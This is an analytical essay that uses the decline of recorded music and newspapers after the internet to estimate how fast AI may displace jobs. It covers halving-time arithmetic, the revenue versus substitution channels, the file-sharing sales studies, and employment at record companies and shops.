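# What the digitization of music and newspapers predicts about the pace of AI labor displacement

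## The comparison and how to measure the speed of job loss

Recorded music and newspapers were the first large industries that the internet undercut. From 1999 listeners could copy songs for free over file-sharing networks, and in the same years advertisers found cheaper places online for the ads that had funded newspapers. Both industries shrank over many years. Newspaper publishers took thirteen years from January 2001 to lose half their jobs, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and computer code on request, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It can do many of the tasks that people in call centres, offices and media companies do for pay. Will AI take as long to shrink employment in services as the internet took in music and newspapers?

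Writers use the comparison for different purposes. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, uses it to discuss artists' livelihoods, at a time when US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. In Politano's account, the file-sharing service Napster and its successors drove down the price of a song until streaming companies could acquire whole catalogues and charge little for access, and musicians came to treat recordings as advertising for their concerts. Vázquez (2025), in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?*, uses the comparison to discuss copyright, in the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. Vázquez, a law professor who worked for Virgin Music in the 1990s, recalls that lawsuits failed to stop the copying and that cheap licensed services won paying customers,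 and favours licensing deals between musicians and AI companies. The article makes no forecast about employment, so estimates of how long jobs will last have to come from other sources.

In *How the Internet Rewired Work*, Sigelman (2025), president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, argues that the internet changed employment slowly overall but was "a cliff" for a few occupations. Travel agents mostly booked trips and meter readers mostly read meters, so software could take over nearly the whole job. Finance managers and plumbers do many different tasks, and the internet could take over only some of them. Sigelman expects AI to follow the same pattern. That forecast depends on AI doing single tasks within jobs and leaving the coordination, judgement and responsibility to people. If AI also takes over the coordination, it could do nearly the whole job in more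 occupations, as software could for travel agents.

### Five stages to time

A new technology does not reduce employment in one step. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, draw from the history of factories and electric motors the lesson that technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment arrive at different dates. For music and newspapers it helps to divide the sequence more finely:

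1. The technology becomes available. Napster opened in 1999.
2. People or firms use it widely. Napster had reached 80 million users when it closed in 2001.
3. Revenue falls at the companies that sold the older product.
4. Those companies employ fewer people.
5. Institutions change. Courts rule, rights holders grant licences, new business models such as Spotify's settle in, and workers retrain.

An adjustment lag is the time between one stage and the next. Even the early stages are hard to date, because the date of "wide use" depends on whether one counts workers or businesses. Esposito and Zhang cite surveys in which 45 percent of employed US adults used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026, but only 24 percent of US employer businesses reported using AI in October 2026.

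The lags also matter for where the economy ends up. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which the same share of work eventually goes to machines whatever the pace, and in which retraining programmes can take only a limited number of people a year. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and about 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently. If the same transition takes 4.4 years, 26 percent of displaced workers leave permanently, because queues for retraining lengthen, wages dip in the sectors that absorb the newcomers, and more people give up. Levy Yeyati set the 8 percent using data on displaced workers, so only the increase is a result of the model, which assumes that the number of retraining places does not grow when displacement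 is faster. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes the pace of the fourth stage relative to the fifth a concern in its own right.

### Lost revenue and lost tasks

Displacement is the loss of paid work because a technology does the task, or because it destroys the revenue that paid for the task. An accounting identity separates the two. Let R be an employer's yearly revenue, L the number of people it employs, w their average yearly pay, and s labour's share of revenue, meaning the fraction of revenue that goes on pay. The total pay bill is wL. It is also sR. Therefore

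L = sR/w

and employment can fall only if revenue falls, labour's share falls or average pay rises.

A hypothetical newspaper with revenue of $10 million, a labour share of 40 percent and average pay of $50,000 employs 80 people. If advertisers leave and revenue drops to $6 million, the paper can employ 48 people at the same labour share and average pay. This is the revenue channel, in which jobs disappear because customers or advertisers stop paying the employer.

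A hypothetical customer-support company starts with the same revenue, labour share and pay, and therefore the same 80 employees. It keeps all its clients and its $10 million in revenue, but software answers many of the queries, and labour's share of revenue falls from 40 to 24 percent. This company also ends up with 48 employees. Here jobs disappear through the substitution channel, in which an employer can produce the same output with fewer workers, while its revenue may hold steady or grow.

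Both employers have shed 32 jobs, but the newspaper is $4 million poorer, while the support company saves $1.6 million a year, less the cost of the software. The support company can cut jobs sooner because it does not have to wait for its customers to leave, which removes the third stage of the sequence and its lag. However, a profitable employer can also put off a disruptive reorganisation for years, at least until a cheaper competitor turns up, whereas a newspaper that cannot meet its payroll has to cut.

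Revenue growth can also offset a fall in labour's share. If labour's share falls by a fifth while revenue grows by a quarter, employment does not change. Esposito and Zhang model this offset by assuming that AI makes existing work cheaper and that companies then need time to sell more. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, and hours recover after about three years. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours never fall more than about a quarter of a percent below where they would have been. These figures depend heavily on how fast companies can expand their sales, which Esposito and Zhang assume because payroll data cannot yet determine it.

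The identity holds by definition, so it does not show why any of its terms changed. Labour's share of a newspaper's revenue falls if the paper hires an outside printer, even without new technology. Average pay rises if an employer stops recruiting juniors, because juniors earn less.

### Layoffs and attrition

An employer that has 80 workers and needs 48 can lay off 32, or it can shrink through attrition by not replacing people who leave. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this choice determines who bears the loss. Layoffs fall on people who already have jobs. A hiring freeze protects those workers but shuts out people looking for their first job, and leaving vacancies unfilled gradually reduces the number of junior workers.

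How quickly attrition shrinks a workforce depends on how often people leave. If 10 percent of employees leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, a staff of 80 falls to 48 in a little under five years. If 30 percent leave each year, it takes less than a year and a half. An occupation with high turnover can therefore shrink quickly without any layoff announcements.

Much of the recent US evidence points to reduced hiring as the main cause of the fall in young workers' employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies hired fewer juniors, with departures playing a smaller part. Public statistics are less clear. Meng and Chen show that the same net fall in young workers' employment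 can appear to come from reduced hiring or from increased separations, depending on whether one counts people who start and leave within a single quarter.

### Halving time

Halving time is the number of years an industry or occupation takes to lose half its employment, counted from a stated starting date. If employment falls by a constant fraction d each year, the fraction left after t years is (1 − d)^t. Setting that equal to one half and solving for t gives

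halving time = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A decline of 2 percent a year halves employment in about 34 years, 5 percent in about 14 years, and 12.5 percent in about 5.

Converting losses to halving times makes losses over different periods comparable. Sigelman reports that the number of US counter clerks fell by 30 percent between 2015 and 2023, as ordering kiosks and then apps spread, which implies a halving time of between 15 and 16 years. He also reports that the number of payroll clerks fell by 70 percent between 1970 and 1980, which implies a halving time of under six years. The payroll figure needs some caution because the Census Bureau overhauled its list of occupations between those two censuses, so part of the fall may be relabelling.

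Real declines rarely keep a constant pace. In Levy Yeyati's model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so yearly displacement starts small, peaks when adoption is half complete, and then tapers off. A halving time calculated from the early years of such a curve is much too long.

### Three measurement traps

The choice of starting date can change the measured speed of job loss several-fold. US newspaper employment peaked at 457,800 in June 1990, before the web reached the public, according to a longer series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the next decade it fell by less than 1 percent a year, a pace at which halving would have taken more than 80 years. Employment actually halved in roughly 22 years from that peak. Counting from January 2001, it halved in 13 years, and from January 2008 it fell at a pace that would halve it in about 9 years.

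Choosing a start date is difficult for AI too. Esposito and Zhang date each technology from its first usable product, which for generative AI they take to be GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019. By that measure, the 45 percent of workers using AI in 2026 comes at year seven, close to the internet's 42 percent in 2001, six years after it opened to commerce. If we count from ChatGPT's release instead, AI reached the same level in three and a half years, which makes its adoption look nearly twice as fast as the internet's. A late start date can also lead researchers to misidentify the cause of a decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also reviews work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in highly exposed occupations, those in which AI can perform a large share of the tasks, peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT existed.

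An industry's jobs also differ from an occupation's jobs. The newspaper industry employs press operators, drivers and advertising sellers as well as reporters, and reporters also work in television and online. Total newspaper employment halved in under twelve years from 2004. Newsroom employment took about fifteen years, until 2019, to halve, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Employment in newspaper newsrooms*. A forecast for journalists that uses the industry's rate of job loss will therefore be too fast.

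It is also hard to define the industry that is gaining jobs. Employment in US internet publishing and broadcasting overtook newspaper employment in October 2015, but Nieman Lab's *There are now more Americans working for online only outlets than newspapers* (2016) cautions that the internet category includes many jobs unlike those at a newspaper, so the figures don't show that newspaper jobs simply moved online. Estimates of the category's size also differ. For January 2001, one Bureau of Labor Statistics series puts employment in internet publishing and broadcasting at 51,811, and another puts it at 112,300. With AI, an industry total could hide a fall in one occupation. Across 72 US industries, Esposito and Zhang find no clear link through early 2026 between exposure to AI language models and job losses at existing workplaces. They expect any effect to appear first within particular occupations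 and in the hiring of newcomers.

Measuring job loss also requires estimating the counterfactual, what would have happened to revenue or jobs without the technology. This estimate can matter more than the count. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report on US white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but it was 1.5 million below where it would have been if its 2005–19 growth had continued. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, though they acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. A baseline that accounted for those two factors would give a smaller shortfall.

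Earlier downturns provide another baseline. Meng and Chen compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in industries exposed to AI and in others, up to the end of 2025. Young people's employment in the exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to the other groups. But the same comparison shows falls of between 15 and 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier downturns, whereas this time they show no clear loss. This difference suggests that AI may have played a role, but Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data.

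A flat employment series is just as hard to interpret. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an AI improvement that spreads over seven years lowers total paid hours by too little to detect in payroll statistics.

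## Recorded-music revenue after Napster

US recorded-music revenue peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999, the year Napster opened. This figure is from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, which values recordings at retail prices. Revenue fell to $6.9 billion by 2015, then rose quickly as listeners took out streaming subscriptions. Before adjusting for inflation, it passed the 1999 total in 2021. After adjusting for inflation, revenue in 2024 was still more than a third below the peak.

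World revenue followed much the same path. It was nearly $27 billion in 2000, a year after the peak, according to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies worldwide. WIPO Magazine's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (2025) gives $14 billion for 2014, when CDs were still the main source of income, and $29.6 billion for 2024. The fall took fifteen years, and revenue recovered in current dollars within the next ten.

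| | Revenue, current dollars | Change from first year shown | Revenue, 2025 dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1999 (retail) | $14.6bn | | $28.2bn | |
| US 2015 | $6.9bn | −53% | $9.3bn | −67% |
| US 2021 | $15.0bn | +3% | $17.8bn | −37% |
| US 2024 | $17.7bn | +21% | $18.2bn | −36% |
| World 2000 (wholesale) | $27bn | | $50bn | |
| World 2014 | $14bn | −48% | $19bn | −62% |
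| World 2025 | $31.7bn | +17% | $31.7bn | −37% |

The inflation adjustment uses US consumer prices throughout.

Recorded-music revenue fell over many years rather than collapsing in the first year or two. Liebowitz (2014), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?*, tracks revenue adjusted for inflation, excluding fees for broadcasts and for music in films. In 2000, US revenue on that measure was 5 percent below its 1999 level. It was 26 percent below in 2003, 47 percent below in 2007 and 70 percent below in 2013. Revenue halved in a little over eight years in the US and in about ten in the rest of the world.

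### Is $11.5 billion a record?

The RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* for 2025 reports a record total of $11.5 billion, but Politano writes that the industry never regained its peak CD-era earnings, "even without adjusting for inflation". The two claims can't both be true of the same data series.

Most of the conflict comes from a change in what the RIAA counts. Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026) explains that the RIAA switched from retail to wholesale values with its report on the first half of 2025, to match international practice. Retail values include the share that shops, or companies such as Spotify, keep, while wholesale values cover only the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. The $11.5 billion for 2025 is a wholesale figure and the $14.6 billion for 1999 is a retail one, so the gap of about a fifth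 between them doesn't show that revenue fell. At retail prices, the 2024 total was $17.7 billion, well above 1999.

Politano specifically compares streaming revenue with the physical sales of the 1990s. Streaming brought in $9.5 billion wholesale in 2025. The industry's wholesale total was 63 percent of its retail total in 2024, and at that ratio, streaming's 2025 revenue would be about $15 billion at retail, roughly what all recordings brought in at the peak. The claim that revenue never recovered is therefore wrong in current dollars but right after adjusting for inflation.

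The RIAA's "record" for 2025 is not adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999. The 2025 figure would be a record in real terms only if labels and artists received less than $6.0 billion in 1999, or 41 percent of what customers paid. That is hard to believe, since their share is now 63 percent. Revenue grew by 3.1 percent in 2025, when inflation was 2.7 percent, and it grew more slowly than prices in 2024. At the 2025 pace, US revenue would take about a century to regain its 1999 purchasing power.

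The IFPI's world total needs the same correction for inflation. Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026) reports an eleventh straight year of growth. The IFPI already counts at wholesale prices, which avoids the retail problem, but exchange rates also affect its totals. As Liebowitz notes, the IFPI converts every currency to dollars at a single year's rates, and its old totals change when it updates those rates. The 2025 figure is 7.1 percent above the $29.6 billion published for 2024, although the IFPI puts growth at 6.4 percent. The $27 billion figure for 2000 is therefore rough, but $31.7 billion would be a record after inflation only if revenue in 2000 was below $17 billion.

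### What streaming added

Streaming ended the decline, but part of its revenue replaced other sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *La digitalización y las industrias de contenidos*, report that US streaming revenue rose by 68.5 percent in 2016, to $3.9 billion, while total revenue rose by 11.4 percent, to $7.65 billion. Streaming revenue thus grew by about $1.6 billion while total revenue grew by $0.8 billion, so about half of streaming's growth only offset losses on CDs and downloads.

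Streaming now has much less left to replace. It accounted for 82 percent of US revenue in 2025, while song and album downloads, once expected to be the industry's future, accounted for about 2 percent. Paid subscriptions brought in $5.9 billion at wholesale that year from 106.5 million accounts, or about $55 per account. Further growth depends on adding subscribers or charging them more. US services added 15.1 million accounts in 2020, but 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.5 million in 2025. Spotify raised its monthly US price from $10.99 to $11.99 in July 2024 and to $12.99 in February 2026. Streaming has more room to grow worldwide. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) shows that global streaming revenue grew by 7.7 percent, or $1.6 billion, in 2025.

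### Did file sharing cause the fall?

Record companies from the start blamed file sharing for their falling revenue. Economists have argued about its effect for most of the time since, partly because people both download and buy hit albums more than unpopular ones. A simple comparison across albums therefore makes file sharing appear to increase sales.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) tried to avoid this problem in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* by using records of actual downloads. They obtained the logs of two file-sharing servers for 17 weeks at the end of 2002 and matched 47,709 downloads by US users to songs on 680 albums whose weekly US sales they knew. They then used German school holidays, which made downloading easier without making Americans like an album more. Americans got about one in six of their files from German users, and German teenagers had more time to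 trade music when they were off school. If downloads displace purchases, US sales of an album should fall when German holidays make it easier to download.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found a strong positive correlation between downloads and sales in the raw data. It weakened when they compared each album only with itself in other weeks, and it disappeared when they used only the changes in downloading predicted by the holidays. Their main estimate was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.194, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taking all their results together, including the least precise, they could rule out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, but not a smaller one. That limit is 3 percent of sales and less than a third of the decline in 2002. They suggested that most downloaders would never have paid for the music.

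In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, Liebowitz (2016) calculated that German school holidays added less than 0.2 percent to the files available to Americans, far too little to affect US downloading measurably. He also noted that the published averages put 9.9 million of 12.5 million German pupils, or 79 percent, on holiday in a typical week, about four times what the school calendar implies. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) replied that Liebowitz had wrongly left out pupils under 12 and over 17, and that their result survived when they dropped December from the data, but they did not explain the 79 percent. In *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, Liebowitz (2017) then showed that their holiday dates and download dates were misaligned by a week.

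These problems are serious because every instrument in the 2007 paper builds on the holiday variable. Holiday figures with the wrong size and dates should predict American downloading poorly. In the paper they predict it very well, which suggests that they tracked something else that changed over the autumn. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had not released their main data when Liebowitz wrote, so nobody else could check.

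Even with clean data, the method could miss part of the harm. It tests whether downloads of an album reduce that album's sales, after removing any trend that all albums share. But someone who downloads free music and stops going to record shops buys less of everything, including albums they never downloaded. To address this, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf scaled up their download counts to match the growth in file sharing and still found no effect. They also found that 90 percent of the downloaders they surveyed had recently bought a CD, but those people could still have been buying fewer CDs than before.

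At the other extreme, Liebowitz (2005) compared 99 American cities and found that record sales fell further where more people used the internet, by enough to account for the entire national decline. The published version, Liebowitz (2008), estimated that file sharing reduced sales by more than the actual decline. The weakness of this method is that it uses internet use as a proxy for file sharing, and internet access also gives people other new ways to spend their time. In the same study, internet use reduced television viewing and radio listening by 7 to 13 percent, and some of the effect on record sales could likewise come from people spending time online instead.

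In *Piracy on the High C's*, Rob and Waldfogel (2004) surveyed 412 students at four US institutions about the albums they had bought and downloaded. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Survey shows downloading costs music companies sales* (2004) described the sample as "admittedly non-representative". Each album downloaded reduced purchases by about 0.2 albums, and possibly by much more. Among University of Pennsylvania undergraduates, downloading cut spending on hit albums released from 1999 to 2003 from $126 to $100 per person. The students also valued the music they downloaded at a third to a half less than the music they bought. This partly supports Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, since students would not have bought much of the music they downloaded. However, students downloaded more than most people, so the survey probably overstates the effect on the whole market.

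Hong (2013), in *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales*, compared how music spending changed after Napster arrived in households with internet access, which could use it, and in households without access. But many households were getting connected at the same time, which could lower average spending in the online group even if nobody bought less music. For example, if ten online households each spend $40 a quarter on music, and ten more that have always spent $20 then go online, the average among online households drops to $30. In simple versions of the comparison, file sharing appears to explain the whole decline in sales. After correcting for the changing mix of households, Hong attributed about 20 percent of the decline to file sharing, with the effect driven entirely by households with children aged 6 to 17. The estimate in an earlier version, Hong (2004), was 33 percent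 for the year 2000.

Liebowitz objects that Hong's corrected figure was really 40 percent. It fell to 20 percent only because Hong counted the effect as zero for groups in which it was not statistically significant. The objection is fair because a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the effect in those groups was zero.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Study | What it compares | Share of the sales decline due to file sharing |
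|---|---|---|
| Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf | The same albums in different weeks of 2002 | About zero, and under a third |
| Hong | Households with and without internet access | 20 to 40% |
| Rob and Waldfogel | College students, 2003 | 35% or 140% |
| Liebowitz | 99 US cities | About 200% |

Some of the disagreement is only about units. A displacement rate of 0.2, a 20 percent fall in sales and 20 percent of the fall in sales sound alike but are very different findings. Multiplying the purchases lost per download by the ratio of downloads to legal sales gives the approximate percentage fall in sales caused by file sharing. Dividing that by the actual percentage fall gives the share of the decline that file sharing explains. In a later student survey by Waldfogel, for example, each downloaded song displaced 0.27 of a purchase, and students downloaded 1.22 songs for every one they bought, which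 implies a 33 percent loss of sales. US sales had fallen by about half at the time, so file sharing explained about two-thirds of the fall.

In *File-Sharing and Copyright* (2009), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf concluded from the literature that piracy could explain perhaps a fifth of the decline. Liebowitz argues that they reached this number by mixing up the measures, and his recalculation is persuasive. He converted the twelve studies that found harm to a common scale, and only one had a result as low as 20 percent. The average share of the decline explained by piracy was slightly over 100 percent, and it was still 89 percent when he added the two published studies that found no harm.

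The average is weaker evidence than it looks because it gives every study equal weight, ignores their margins of error, and includes two studies by Liebowitz himself. Several of the studies use internet access as a stand-in for file sharing, so they have the same weakness as his city comparison. Rob and Waldfogel's two figures show how much a single study's estimate can depend on its method. They got 35 percent by comparing students directly and 140 percent by using broadband access to predict who downloads. Everyone at Penn had broadband and students elsewhere often did not, so the second method partly compares Penn with other colleges.

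File sharing can cause more than 100 percent of a decline in sales if sales would otherwise have grown. Liebowitz gives the example of a firm that sells 10 CDs in one year and 8 five years later, but whose sales would have grown by 4 percent a year, to 12.17, without file sharing. Sales fell by 2 CDs, but the loss from file sharing is 4.17, or 208 percent of the recorded decline. His 2008 estimate uses the same reasoning and implies that music sales would otherwise have grown by 3.6 percent a year, a rate he calls typical of the three decades before Napster.

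Much of the dispute is about what revenue would have been without file sharing. In their 2016 reply, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf say that revenue, adjusted for inflation, hardly grew for twenty years and then rose by about 75 percent in the 1990s. Growth averaged about 2 percent a year over the thirty years, but nearly all of it came in the last decade. If the 1990s were unusual, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

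### Replacement buying and single songs

CDs raised music sales in the 1990s because people who already owned an album on vinyl or cassette bought it again on disc. Once they had replaced their collections, they stopped. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf point out that the industry had gone through a similar decline before the internet, when vinyl sales fell in the late 1970s and revenue dropped by 30 to 40 percent after inflation. Downloads did not set off another round of replacement buying, and with streaming there is nothing to replace.

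This is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but nobody in this debate has measured it well. The most striking evidence is that average spending on CDs fell by 43 percent between 1999 and 2004 among US households without a computer, which could hardly have been sharing files. But Hong's problem applies here too, because many of the households that had no computer in 1999 had bought one by 2004. If those were the keener music buyers, average spending among households without a computer would have fallen even if no household had changed its habits.

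Unbundling came later, when Apple opened its iTunes store in the US in 2003 and refused to sell an album unless the record company also let customers buy each song separately. A listener who wanted three songs from a $15 album could now buy them for about $3, and the record company lost $12 without any illegal copying. Record companies had accepted these terms under pressure, and Apple also held out for lower prices than they wanted.

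Unbundling can explain little of the decline before 2005. Revenue was already down 26 percent after inflation in the year iTunes opened, and digital sales had no notable effect on the industry until 2005. After that, they probably mattered a good deal. Liebowitz's figures imply that revenue per unit sold, after inflation, fell by only about 6 percent between 1999 and 2005, then by about a quarter in the next five years.

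Liebowitz doubts that unbundling explains the decline. He argues that cheaper digital music should have raised unit sales, but they kept falling, as they would if piracy were reducing demand. However, he counts ten single songs as one album, so a listener who buys three songs instead of an album registers as a 70 percent drop in units. Unbundling would therefore also reduce unit sales.

The few studies that run past 2005 also suggest that other causes became more important. Liebowitz's review includes only two, which together attribute about 70 percent of the total decline since 1999 to file sharing. One of them, Waldfogel's later survey, implies that file sharing had reduced sales by 33 percent by 2008–09. Unit sales had already fallen by 26 percent by 2005. If file sharing caused all of that drop, it can have caused only about 7 of the next 23 percentage points of decline. The rest would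 be due to unbundling, lower digital prices, the end of replacement buying and the 2008 recession, when US revenue dropped sharply and revenue elsewhere did not.

Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books, and Television*, says that most scholars in the field now blame unpaid copying for "the lion's share" of the lost revenue. That is probably right for the years up to 2005, though Hong's result is a reason to be less confident than Liebowitz's average suggests. The evidence that copying caused most of the steeper fall after 2005 is much thinner.

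### How fast a free substitute worked

In the four years after 1999, US recorded-music revenue fell by about 7 percent a year after inflation. If file sharing caused the whole decline and sales would otherwise have been flat, it reduced revenue at that rate. If Hong is right that it caused 20 percent of the decline, it reduced revenue by little more than 1 percent a year. If Liebowitz is right that sales would otherwise have grown by 3.6 percent a year, the loss was nearer 11 percent a year. Even at that highest rate, and with almost any song available free, file sharing would have taken about six years to halve the revenue that the industry would otherwise have had.

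One reason is that the free product was not very good. In late 2002 it took about 20 minutes to find and download a song, and users did not complete 63 percent of their attempts. Only a third of American users in Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's data had broadband. Most stereos could not play the files, and many people had no CD burner. Copies became a closer substitute for purchased music as broadband, CD burners and portable players such as the iPod spread. US revenue fell most in later years, by 15 percent in 2007 and 23 percent in 2008, although by then people were also buying single songs and the economy was in recession.

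The music industry's delay in offering legal downloads may have made its losses worse. Waldfogel notes that four years passed between Napster and iTunes, long enough for listeners to get used to paying nothing. Television networks moved faster. YouTube appeared in February 2005, and by the autumn of 2006 the networks were putting virtually all their shows online themselves. Revenue from film, television and books never fell as music revenue did, though much larger files also protected films.

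The uneven pace would have misled anyone forecasting from the early data. Revenue fell by about 6 percent a year in 2000 and 2001. At that rate it would have taken between eleven and twelve years to halve, but it halved in a little over eight.

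## Jobs in music: shops, labels and musicians

In 2002 about 62,000 Americans worked in record shops and about 32,000 worked for record companies, music publishers and recording studios. At least 200,000 more were musicians or singers. Falling record sales reduced employment most in the shops. Record companies shrank more slowly, and the number of musicians grew.

### Record companies and studios

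*Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) tracks the sound-recording industry using the Economic Census, a survey of businesses that the US government conducts every five years. The industry includes music publishers and studios as well as record companies. Between 2002 and 2017, its revenue fell 35 percent, from $20.9 billion to $13.5 billion in 2017 dollars, and its employment fell 24 percent, from 31,923 to 24,369.

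The industry therefore lost about 1,000 jobs for each $1 billion of yearly revenue lost. In 2002 it had employed about 1,500 people per $1 billion, so jobs fell about two-thirds as much as revenue in percentage terms. Revenue per worker dropped from about $655,000 to $554,000. It should have risen if software had been replacing staff, so falling revenue probably caused these job losses.

Record companies account for nearly all of the loss. Their figures in this table are the industry total minus publishers and studios, so they include a few smaller businesses.

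| | Jobs 2002 | Jobs 2007 | Jobs 2012 | Jobs 2017 | Change in jobs, 2002–17 | Change in revenue, 2002–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record companies | 19,830 | 14,248 | 11,862 | 12,751 | −36% | −49% |
| Music publishers | 5,943 | 6,253 | 5,645 | 6,197 | +4% | +2% |
| Recording studios | 6,150 | 6,566 | 6,311 | 5,421 | −12% | 0% |
| Whole industry | 31,923 | 27,067 | 23,818 | 24,369 | −24% | −35% |

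Publishers own the rights to songs and earn money when somebody broadcasts or performs one, which probably protected them. GarageBand, a program for Apple computers and phones, does much of what a recording studio does, yet studios employed slightly more people in 2012 than in 2002. Yearly figures from the Census Bureau (2023), which differ a little from the Economic Census, show studio employment rising from 5,112 in 2017 to 5,441 in 2020. The number of self-employed people with sound-recording businesses also grew, from about 11,000 in 1999 to 25,000 in 2016, so home recording seems to have added producers without reducing employment at studios.

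Record companies at first cut jobs slightly faster than they lost revenue, then much more slowly. From 2002 to 2007, their revenue fell by 25 percent and their employment by 28 percent. Over the next five years, revenue fell by 44 percent and employment by 17 percent. The early cuts may have been a delayed response to losses before 2002. Later, companies that had already cut deeply still needed people to manage their catalogues.

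These figures start three years after Napster opened, so they miss the beginning of the decline. The yearly federal series *Employment for Information* goes back further. It is available on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and its totals are higher, partly because they include self-employed people. Employment in sound recording stayed between 42,500 and 44,000 from 1997 to 2001, then dropped to 37,600 in 2002. The industry seems to have kept its staff through the first two years of falling revenue. Counting from 1999 would increase the lost revenue but probably add few lost jobs, so employment would look even less sensitive to revenue.

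The same series suggests that the jobs eventually came back. Averages over several years are more informative than single years, which are unreliable (the series shows employment jumping by 63 percent in 2009). The industry averaged about 43,100 jobs in 1997–2001, 28,900 in 2012–16 and, with the latest revisions from FRED, about 42,000 in 2022–25. In 2024, revenue after inflation was still more than a third below its peak. Many of the new jobs may be self-employment, since employers in the Economic Census increased their staff by only 2 percent between 2012 and 2017, while their revenue grew by about 12 percent.

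Waldfogel also reproduces a conflicting government count of employees, which shows almost no change in sound-recording jobs between 1999 and 2016. If both counts were right and covered the same businesses, the industry would have had to add nearly 9,000 employees between 1999 and 2002, while its revenue was falling. More likely, the two counts cover different businesses.

### Record shops

Record shops employed about twice as many people as the sound-recording industry. Their employment reached 77,894 in 1995, dropped to 64,347 by 1998 and climbed back to 75,988 in 2000, the year after Napster opened, according to yearly government counts reprinted in *NAICS 451220*. By 2003 it had fallen by a quarter from its 2000 level. It then held steady until 2005, even though another 900 shops closed, because the average shop had more staff. The 2000 figure may be partly noise, since it implies a 13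 percent jump in one year. From 1999 to 2005, employment fell by only 15 percent.

New Geography published estimates from EMSI, a private labour-market data firm, that show record-shop jobs falling 64 percent, from 84,884 in 2001 to 30,416 in 2010. EMSI's 2001 total is about a fifth higher than the government's, so the two series aren't directly comparable. But the government count fell by only 18 percent between 2001 and 2005, which suggests that most of the decline came after 2005.

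| | Period | Change in jobs | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record shops, government count | 2000–05 | −25% | 12 years |
| Record shops, EMSI estimate | 2001–10 | −64% | 6 years |
| Record companies | 2002–12 | −40% | 13 to 14 years |
| Recording studios | 2002–17 | −12% | over 80 years |

People at the time misjudged, in both directions, how fast record shops would decline. In *Market Power in Music Retailing*, Fox (2005) quotes a journalist who predicted in 2000 that record shops would be extinct within 12 months. In January 2001 the electronics retailer Best Buy paid $685 million for Musicland, a chain of more than 1,300 stores. By June 2003 it had handed Musicland to a buyer who paid no cash but took on the chain's debts.

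### Discounters, downloads and file sharing

Record shops had been losing customers for a decade before Napster. Their share of US music sales fell from 71.7 percent in 1989 to 50.8 percent in 1998, according to RIAA figures in Fox, while the share of other stores, mainly discounters such as Wal-Mart, Best Buy and Target, rose from 15.6 to 34.4 percent. The discounters bought CDs for about $12 and sold them for less than $10 to attract people who would then buy other things. Wal-Mart could afford to lose money on music, which made up only 2 percent of its sales, but a record shop could not.

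Even so, record shops employed more people in 1999 (67,180) than in 1990 (60,123). Their share of the market was shrinking, but the market was growing fast enough to make up for it. Once the market stopped growing, the loss of share started to lead to job losses.

Between 1999 and 2003, the shrinking music market and record shops' falling share of it reduced the shops' sales by about the same amount. US music revenue fell by 26 percent after inflation, and record shops' share of sales fell by a quarter, from 44.5 to 33.2 percent. Together, these cut the shops' music sales by about 45 percent. File sharing accounts for about half of that loss if it caused the entire decline in the market, and about a tenth if it caused 20 percent of the decline, as Hong estimated. If sales would otherwise have grown by 3.6 percent a year, as Liebowitz argues, file sharing accounts for about three-fifths.

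Other data suggest that discounters played a smaller role. The market research firm SoundScan, which Fox also cites, found that specialist chains and independent shops still had 61.2 percent of sales in 2003, down from 73.7 percent in 1996. On those figures, the shrinking market did more damage than competition from discounters.

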